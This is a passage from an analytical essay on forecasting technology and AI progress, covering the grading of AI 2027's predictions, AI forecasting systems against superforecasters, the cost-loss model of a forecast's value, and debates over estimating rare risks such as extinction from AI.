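*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its programming and research. During 2027, the systems advance from automating all coding to superintelligence. Although the forecast is written as a narrative, it includes enough dated figures for others to check.

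The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, was also the first to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario. If the scenario reaches some level after six months and the world takes nine, the pace is 6/9, or about 67%. The group put the overall pace at roughly 65% in February 2026.

Progress relative to the story's forecasts varied widely by measure. In the story, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The story's leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the story, to about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. METR's time horizon grew at either 104% or 66% of the forecast pace, because the graph published with the story had an error and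 the comparison used both the corrected and the original curves.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The 65% gives equal weight to each category of prediction. The average of the individual predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors sensibly preferred the 65%, the least flattering of the three, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered a less direct measure of progress.

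In July 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to about 75%, within a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, since the SWE-bench forecast had been one of the worst. An outside grader using a fixed list of predictions would show more clearly whether the world had moved closer to the story.

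The pace can also be used to shift the story's dates:

new date = start + (date in the story − start) / pace

The scenario's 2027 events take place 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this becomes 32 to 51 months, so the advance to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But this assumes a constant pace, while the scenario depends on progress speeding up as AI takes over research, which is its most important claim. As with the World3 runs, most of the years tested so far come before the scenario departs from simpler expectations.

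### Scenarios, medians and modes

*AI 2027* shouldn't be graded the same way as the LEAP medians because it is a scenario that combines many details. The chance that all of them come true is close to zero, even if each is likely. Even ten independent details with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all happening. Counting the correct details has the same problem as Kurzweil's record, where the result depended on how graders divided a passage into predictions. Comparing the scenario's pace with actual progress is a better test because it measures the size of the errors, but it doesn't show whether the authors had the right amount of confidence.

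Scenarios caused problems for LEAP too. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* argued that the institute had misreported what the experts' answers meant. The scenario would also be hard to grade if AI could outcompete any software engineer but couldn't write prize-worthy novels.

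A forecaster's median is the value they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. One outcome far from the median therefore proves little, but over many independent questions, about half the outcomes should fall on each side.

Todd notes that *AI 2027* described its authors' mode, the single most likely course of events, and that a mode usually comes earlier than the median. This is because an invention can arrive only a few years earlier than expected but many decades later. Suppose the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such lopsided quantities, with a median of four years and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. Then

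mode = 4 × e^(−0.8²) ≈ 2.1 years

and the chance that the invention arrives by then is only 21%. Someone who publishes modes like this one and is perfectly calibrated will look too optimistic about 79% of the time. A pace of 75% is therefore no sign that the authors of *AI 2027* were biased. It would be a sign of bias if they had presented the story as their median.

### Why were most forecasts too slow?

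One explanation is that forecasters used base rates from a slower period. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a reasonable compromise at the time. Events during 2025 seemed to support the slower trend. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, enthusiasts had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, would also make AI better at messier work, but it became apparent that this wasn't happening. *AI 2027* also pushed back its dates that year.

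Forecasters may also have misread benchmark scores, which usually follow an S-shaped curve. The curve becomes a straight line if one plots the log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), instead of the percentage *p*. Todd admits to missing this. On the log-odds scale, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to nearly 20%.

The top score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in percentage points gives about 68% for September 2026, while extending it in log-odds gives 89%, much closer to the actual 94%. The log-odds forecast also depends on which scores the forecaster includes in the trend, since starting from o3's 24% in December 2024 gives only 55%.

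As in the 2022 tournament, the misses may also share a single cause. All five outcomes in the LEAP table were above the forecasts. If the outcomes were independent and equally likely to be above or below the forecasts, this would happen about 3% of the time. If all five depended on how much models improved, the chance was 50%, and the table is hardly any evidence of bias.

The same reasoning applies to the people who did well. If AI had stalled in 2026, the bullish forecasters would have been wrong on every question together, and the cautious ones would have looked wise. Matthews (2026) argues in *The AI people have been right a lot* that their record reflects judgment. Matthews, a journalist who dismissed worries about AI in 2015, now trusts the people who took them seriously at the time. One example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would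 be $520 billion in 2026. The actual figure was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. But Matthews, like Luu, mostly picked people who had become known for being right. Matthews also mentions the Extropians, earlier futurists whose similar style of speculation went badly wrong.

Ajeya Cotra's record is better evidence because it began before the outcomes were known. Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, which chance is unlikely to explain. But Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that software forecasts made on 14 January already felt "much too conservative" in February. The most bullish forecasters were not the most accurate on every question either. Members of the AI Futures Project had overestimated progress a year earlier. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo,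 the lead author of *AI 2027*, did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

The evidence best fits the first two explanations, but two unusually fast years aren't enough to show that bullish forecasters will be right about the next ten years.

### Moving yardsticks

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public records of 62 AI systems and found the data too patchy to support the planned forecasting model. Only seven systems had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. METR had produced 73% of the quantitative results, so any flaw in its tasks would affect most of the record.

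Revisions to a benchmark can also mislead forecasters. METR replaced the first version of its time-horizon test with a new one, and Costa compared the seven systems measured on both. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this would see progress speed up even if its pace had not changed. With only seven systems, though, the true factor could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.6.

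Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that test questions sometimes leak into training data. These problems make small differences between forecasters hard to interpret. They can't explain the main errors of 2026, because neither company revenue nor the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem depends on a benchmark.

Benchmarks also favour subjects where a computer can check the answer, which is where AI has improved fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether the gains will spread beyond mathematics and programming. Forecasters who underestimated progress on FrontierMath may therefore have been about right on work that nobody has found a good way to grade. According to Todd, most of them correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026.

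Even forecasters with good records on AI's capabilities have often been wrong about politics and culture. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The story correctly forecast that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and it came close on the size of the largest training runs. But it also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, neither of which happened on the scale Kokotajlo expected. *AI 2027* similarly erred in predicting that China would merge its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, as firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete.

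Nardo's explanation is that people can predict capabilities by extending a line on a logarithmic graph, but have no such line for how governments will react. The AI Digest survey partly supports this. Its least accurate forecast by far was of public concern, which the *AI 2027* team also names as its biggest error. Revenue fits the explanation less well. It had been growing along a fairly steady exponential curve, yet forecasters who extended that curve in 2024 still expected only about half of what the companies earned.

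## AI systems as forecasters

Language models learn from what people have written, including decades of optimistic and pessimistic predictions, so their forecasts could easily be biased in the same ways, even though software has no hopes or fears. The best AI systems now forecast events a few months away about as well as top human forecasters, but there is much less evidence about how well they forecast technological change.

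### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a program that calls one or more language models many times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives a final probability.

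Simpler systems rely more on their instructions. Metaculus tells its own bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no", and one that leads to "yes". It also tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

Many developers also correct the final probabilities using the system's earlier record. The usual correction works on the log odds:

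ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the original forecast, *p*′ is the corrected one, and *a* and *b* are the values that would have given the best scores on past questions. A negative *a* lowers every forecast, and a *b* below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.7, for example, 95% becomes 89%. Metaculus found this correction lowered its bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It also estimates that a good program built around a language model improves accuracy about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

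### Why tests on past events mislead

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened, but it is hard to hide the answers from the model. Its training data may include the outcome, and telling it to ignore that information doesn't work well. Search engines can also reveal the answer, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

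Even the choice of questions can reveal outcomes. If a company shuts down in 2024, few articles will mention it in 2025, so someone who writes test questions from 2025 news will probably leave it out. A forecaster who knows how the test was made can guess that any company in it survived.

Some early claims that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters came from tests on past questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a Brier score of 0.108 on such questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. According to Metaculus, about 1.65% of the system's search results leaked later information, and its live test had only 64 questions and no superforecasters for comparison. Another system scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for the Metaculus crowd, but only after a correction that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999,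 which was worse than the crowd.

### Results on live questions

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids these problems by asking about events that have not happened yet. Its questions come from data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's system, did not differ significantly from superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41). It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

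Such a result can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there is too little data to tell them apart. The comparison is also indirect. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty.

Even so, AI caught up sooner than many people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey that the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI has drawn level but not yet won, though the superforecasters had been the most bullish group about AI, which was unusual for them.

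Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same live questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the shared questions. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

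On those questions, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. If one team gave the actual outcome 61% and the other gave it 50%, the first team would lead by 20 points.

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
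| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 6.5 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer lead. This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the last interval in the table. The professionals could still be several points better or worse than the bots, but a lead as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

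The professionals do better in some other comparisons. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, much worse than the best ten bots did.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, has a commercial interest in this contest, but several of its criticisms are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with people who mostly worked alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project had found that teams forecast better than individuals. Some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, also test access to data more than judgment.

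A more serious concern is that a system may simply copy market prices. When the institute showed these prices to GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A system that copies a good market will score well even if it cannot forecast well unaided. Most questions about future technology have no active market to copy, so a good score obtained this way would be a poor guide to the system's accuracy on them.

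Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rates, in which an AI system did no better than the market and, according to its own output, had relied on market prices. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, compared with a market-implied chance in the low 90s and an AI forecast below 90%. The correct forecast is only weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgment, because moving from 90% to 100% improves the Brier score by just 0.01 when the event happens. If the Fed had not cut rates, a 100% forecast would have received an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

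Some of these objections don't apply to the Metaculus contests, because the professionals make new forecasts each season and the bots can't copy those forecasts. Good Judgment points out that professionals had led those contests "by a large margin", but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026. The contests don't show how much the bots rely on prices from other sites.

Some superforecasters have changed their minds about AI forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks they are close to human performance. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, and attributes the success of AI forecasters mainly to thorough research. A model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. Human forecasters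 often use judgment because they don't have time to work out the base rates.

### A bias towards "yes"

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models for bias on 568 settled Metaculus questions, without letting them search. On average, the models' stated probabilities were higher than the share of questions that resolved yes, by 7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models may have known some of the answers from training, which would have made the bias look smaller than it was.

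The models overestimated how often things would happen, much as Tetlock's experts overestimated change. This bias towards "yes" is not necessarily optimism, because the predicted event may be bad, such as a war, or good, such as a vaccine.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure optimism itself. They gave 16 newer models 60 short scenarios, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. Their score is

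skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and they call a model optimistic if its average skew is positive. By this measure 14 models were optimistic and two, both from Anthropic, were pessimistic.

But the formula can't measure optimism, because it simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if the two probabilities are swapped. A model that put success at 40% and failure at 75% would score +15 and count as optimistic. One that gave every success 90% and every failure 10% would score zero. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example of a distorted forecast, with success at 70% and failure at 15%, scores −15, which is pessimistic by their definition.

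The results show that most models' probabilities add up to more than 100%, by 4 to 17 points on average. This fits Spiro's finding, since a model that leans towards "yes" will overestimate whichever outcome the question names. It also resembles what happened to Tetlock's experts when they imagined several scenarios. The problem disappeared when a scenario stated the base rate.

Cho and Koshiyama also added one sentence of good or bad news to each scenario, for example that a company's founder had ten years of experience or had none. The choice of sentence changed the average estimate by about 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet. Some change is reasonable because experience is relevant evidence, but the test can't show how much is justified.

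A direct test for optimism or pessimism in AI forecasters would group resolved questions by whether "yes" was good news, then compare the average forecast errors between the two groups. Neither study did this, so it remains unclear whether AI forecasters lean either way.

### Shared mistakes

Developers can correct a steady bias towards "yes" with the log-odds formula, but errors that vary by question and affect every model are harder to fix. In Spiro's test the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so three such models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, by the formula used for Ehrlich's five metals. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a shift "from idiosyncratic human error toward systematic model error".

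The 0.77 correlation probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. But human forecasters' errors share outcomes in the same way and typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, so the models do seem to err in unusually similar ways.

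The bias was largest on technology, at 25 percentage points. Human forecasters on Metaculus had the same average bias on technology questions settled before ChatGPT, which suggests that the models may have learned it from people. Only 24 questions were about technology, though, and just 16 of them were from before ChatGPT.

### Forecasting scientific advances

The largest test on science suggests, by contrast, that models are too cautious about dates. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into more than 17,000 questions. They tested six models, and their main results cover advances that appeared after each model's training data ended.

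The models did best on multiple-choice questions about which method would produce an advance. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also well calibrated, with average gaps of 2 to 3 percentage points between their confidence and accuracy. The other four models had gaps of at least 20 points.

Every model was overconfident when predicting whether an advance would happen at all, and did about as well as a coin toss. Answering "no" every time would have been right 57% of the time, better than any of the models.

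These questions are an unrepresentative sample, however. One asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens the effect of painkillers in mice without worsening the painkillers' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", partly on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. This reasoning was sensible, but the question came from a paper that had reported exactly that finding. Wu and colleagues created the "no" cases by altering real results, so very specific claims came true far more often in their test than they do in real life. The models clearly failed to tell real findings from altered ones, but some of their apparent overconfidence may come from how the questions were made.

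The models also dated advances too late, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. Here too the sample exaggerates the bias, because it includes only advances that had already happened. Suppose 100 advances each have an even chance of arriving within two years, and a forecaster correctly gives two years as the median for each. If the chance stays constant over time, about 35 will arrive in the first 15 months. Someone who grades the forecasts at that point will find all 35 too late. Mullins's calculation of errors in years also included only advances that had already happened.

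One live question avoids this problem. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any model had predicted. This is only one question, but human forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

People correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, which had the same background material. But GPT-4o was already an old model, and the people answered after many of the advances had happened. They were told to skip any advances they recognized, but this may not have removed every hint.

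Specialized training may improve AI forecasts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained to compare research ideas outperformed larger models without that training at predicting which ideas would succeed, but the small models' stated confidence was still unreliable.

For now, an AI system's success in general forecasting contests is a poor reason to trust its prediction of when a new technology will arrive. These systems can quickly find past costs, similar inventions and possible technical routes, but a forecaster should still compare their probabilities with a base rate or a measured trend.

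### Conditional and long-range forecasts

Many important questions about technology are conditional, such as how much cheaper batteries will become if governments subsidize them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were improving but still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new test.

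A correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. For example, batteries might get cheaper in countries that subsidize them because governments choose to subsidize technologies that are already improving. To study causes, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. However, a game has fixed rules and far fewer surprises than the real economy.

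AI systems are also weak at forecasting AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before it did. Despite researching thoroughly, the AI systems made the same error as the people.

AI systems' forecasts of events decades away remain almost entirely untested. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest all had answers within about five months, and today's systems are too new to have a longer record. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before, say, 1990 and grade its forecasts for 2020 immediately. But that model would have much less to learn from than current models do, so a poor result would be weak evidence about current models.

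## What an accurate forecast is worth to a decision, and what stories add

An accurate forecast is worth nothing to people who would have done the same thing without it. A farmer or an airline wants to know how much a better forecast will save, which a Brier score does not measure directly. Meteorologists use the cost-loss model, which dates from the 1920s, to estimate this. Richardson explains the model in *Predictability and economic value*, using results from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

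Preparing for an event costs *C*, whether or not the event happens. Being caught unprepared costs *L*. If the event has probability *p*, someone who does not prepare expects to lose *pL*, so preparing is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *pL*. The rule is therefore

prepare if *p* > *C*/*L*

A study of winter road maintenance put this ratio at 0.125. A council with that ratio should grit the roads whenever the chance of ice exceeds 12.5%, even though most of its trips will turn out to be unnecessary.

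### The five forecasters with money at stake

We can apply the rule to the hundred promised technologies, 40 of which arrived. Suppose a company loses 10 each time a technology arrives that it hasn't prepared for. The table shows the company's total cost for each of the five forecasters it could trust.

| Forecaster | Stated chances | *C* = 2 (prepare above 20%) | *C* = 5 (prepare above 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
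| Optimist | 90% for all | 200 | 500 |
| Pessimist | 10% for all | 400 | 400 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 40% for all | 200 | 400 |
| Discriminating optimist | 95% or 40% | 200 | 280 |
| Discriminating forecaster | 80% or 13.3% | 160 | 280 |
| Perfect foresight | 100% or 0% | 80 | 200 |

When preparing for a technology costs 2, the optimist's forecasts are as useful to the company as the base-rate forecaster's, despite a far worse Brier score, because the company prepares for everything in both cases. With the discriminating forecaster's predictions, it prepares only for the 40 stronger technologies, which costs 80, and loses another 80 when eight of the weaker ones arrive. The total of 160 is 40 less than the cost of preparing for everything.

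The discriminating optimist sorts the technologies just as well but gives the weaker group a 40% chance. That is above the 20% threshold, so the company prepares for all of them and gains nothing from the sorting. When preparing costs 5, 40% is below the threshold and the exaggeration does no harm. The value here comes from discrimination, and miscalibration removes it only when it pushes a forecast across the threshold for action.

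The optimist does better than the pessimist when preparation is cheap and worse when it is expensive, although their forecasts and the outcomes are the same in both columns. They tie when *C* is 4, because *C*/*L* then equals the base rate. Whether optimism or pessimism is the more expensive mistake therefore also depends on the cost of preparation, and can't be determined from the Brier score alone.

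Richardson measures a forecast's value as the share of the possible saving that it delivers:

value = (cost using the base rate − cost using the forecast) / (cost using the base rate − cost with perfect foresight)

For the discriminating forecaster this is 0.33 when *C* is 2 and 0.60 when *C* is 5. It peaks at 0.67 when *C* is 4 and falls to zero when *C* is below 1.33 or above 8, because the company then treats both groups alike.

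### The Brier score as an average over users

The Brier score has an exact meaning in this model. Imagine many users who each stand to lose 1 and whose preparation costs *c* range evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster says *p*, and everyone with a cost below *p* prepares. If the event happens, the users with costs above *p* lose 1 when they could have paid *c*. If it does not happen, the users with costs below *p* have wasted *c*. Averaged over all users, the avoidable cost is

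(1 − *p*)²/2 if the event happens, and *p*²/2 if it does not.

Both are half the Brier penalty, so a Brier score is twice the average amount that a forecast's errors cost its users if every ratio of *C* to *L* is equally common.

Real cost-loss ratios seem to be mostly low. Richardson cites estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry. Low ratios matter most for rare events. In one of Richardson's examples, more than 20 millimetres of rain fell in a day on about 2% of occasions. Forecasts made five days ahead had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, yet some users with low ratios could have gained about 60% of the value of perfect foresight.

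The model also shows why it is useful to state a probability. For lighter rain, a yes-or-no forecast gave up to 40% of the possible value to users with a ratio of about 0.3, but nothing to those below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply a different threshold. A confident story about the future has the same drawback as a yes-or-no forecast, because everyone who believes it acts as if they had the same costs.

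*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) applies the method to epidemics, where a negative value means decision-makers would do better to rely on historical frequencies. But the calculation assumes that people can quantify the consequences and care only about their long-run average cost. It also assumes that *L* is known, which is often not the case for disasters.

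### Rare and very large losses

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, thinks that success on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence of how well someone handles real losses. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, the average change is a fall of 2.3%, so the bet is sensible even though it will usually lose.

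The sizes of wars, market crashes and earthquakes have what statisticians call fat tails, meaning that extreme cases are common enough to dominate the total. In a standard model, the chance that the damage exceeds *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*α*) when *x* is large. The average damage in the cases that exceed some threshold *K* is then

*K* × *α* / (*α* − 1)

With an *α* of 3, this is 1.5 times the threshold. With an *α* of 1.15, which Taleb uses as an illustration, it is 7.7 times the threshold. In the second case, someone who correctly forecasts a 5% chance of damage above $1 billion but enters $1 billion as *L* could underestimate the expected loss almost eightfold.

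Errors about rare events barely affect the Brier score. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance and a forecaster says zero, the expected score worsens by 0.000001. But if preparing costs 2 and the event would cost 10,000, anyone who trusts that forecast and doesn't prepare saves 2 and takes on an expected loss of 10.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that forecasting tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The intelligence agencies chose questions with roughly a 10% to 90% chance of a yes answer. Better forecasters are still useful to cautious people because they raise fewer false alarms at any given level of caution. In an illustration loosely based on tournament results, ordinary forecasters who catch 84% of real threats also raise false alarms in 67% of cases without a threat, compared with 50% for superforecasters.

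False alarms do harm partly because they make people less likely to act on later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the cost-loss model and found that it can be better to issue warnings only when the probability is above *C*/*L*. The gain was greatest when users were moderately intolerant of false alarms.

Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit of their methods probably shrinks towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. They also argue that Taleb needs probabilities too. He wants strong precautions against risks that could ruin whole systems, but not against frivolous claims, and someone has to judge which claims are frivolous. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues answered that expert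 judgment fails to reflect extreme risks.

Taleb is right that a good Brier score on ordinary questions doesn't qualify anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. His criticism applies more to yes-or-no questions than to forecasts of quantities, like Farmer and Lafond's cost ranges. A forecaster can also give separate chances for damage above $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Modest changes in a small probability can matter a lot. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. In the cost-loss model, every precaution that cost between a hundredth and a tenth of the loss it would prevent would have become worth taking.

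### Inventions nobody has made yet

Technology is also hard to predict because nobody can fully describe an invention without already having made it. The philosopher Karl Popper based an argument against predicting history on this point. As Mises Wire summarizes it, no rational method can predict the course of history because the growth of knowledge influences that course and can't be rationally predicted.

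In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Walker, the physicist David Deutsch points out that scientists in 1900 had only just discovered radioactivity, so nobody forecasting the world's energy supply could have included nuclear power. Even someone who had somehow learned about it might have concluded that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, without foreseeing the environmental movement that later turned people against nuclear power. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from present knowledge, and a prophecy if it ignores the knowledge that people have yet to create.

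The argument shows that nobody can know the content of a future discovery, but it does not rule out estimating when one will come. A mathematician can give a conjecture a 30% chance of being proved by 2035 without having the proof. The people who extended the solar price trend in 2009 did not need to know which manufacturing changes would make panels cheaper.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper agreed that trends exist and that observing them can be useful, but thought that a trend needs an explanation and can't support an unconditional prediction. Farmer and Lafond's method is partly consistent with that warning, since its ranges, which they tested against past data, allow for the trend to slow or reverse.

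Popper and Deutsch have a stronger case about questions that nobody thinks to ask. No forecaster in 1900 could have given a probability for nuclear reactors. But someone could have estimated the chance that a tenth of the world's electricity in 2000 would come from a source nobody was using yet. Forecasts of results, such as the price of energy or the number of deaths from an infection, can allow for inventions that the forecaster can't picture.

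### Probabilities without precedents

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who doubted that unique events can have probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a narrower objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They don't mind people estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but they think the estimates are too poorly supported to justify restrictions on AI.

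A forecaster can support a probability with past frequencies, as a car insurer does, or with a reliable theory. For asteroids, scientists have some of both. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no comparable events or theory. Estimates vary accordingly. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

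Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record can't help either. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

These numbers are so large mainly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%, so roughly 1,000 questions could be enough to reveal the fault in a contest limited to rare events. But nobody can write 1,000 independent questions that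 resemble human extinction, so the practical conclusion still holds.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people will make claims about such risks anyway, and that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible". Hickman, who works for Metaculus, gives the Russian invasion of Ukraine as an example. On 15 December 2021, an article in Foreign Policy said that Russia probably wouldn't attack, while Metaculus users put the chance of a full invasion or smaller incursion before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast reached 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. "Probably not" and 34% are compatible, but a company that planned to move its staff out of Kyiv once the risk passed 20% could have used only the number. This is a single case, though, and Hickman chose it after the invasion.

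Contradictions are also easier to find when forecasts use numbers instead of adjectives, as another of Hickman's examples shows. An imaginary sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a certain huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%, and says that such an attack would raise the estimated extinction risk to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

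The cost-loss rule can show when a disagreement about a probability matters. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. Both should support a precaution that costs 0.1% of the loss it would prevent and reject one that costs 10%. They should disagree only about precautions that cost between 0.38% and 3% of that loss. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. They also warn that if someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, *C*/*L* becomes zero and any probability, however small, seems to justify any measure.

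Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because people can build a track record on them. Choosing milestones that matter is difficult, since an AI system's exam results are a poor guide to whether it can replace workers.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

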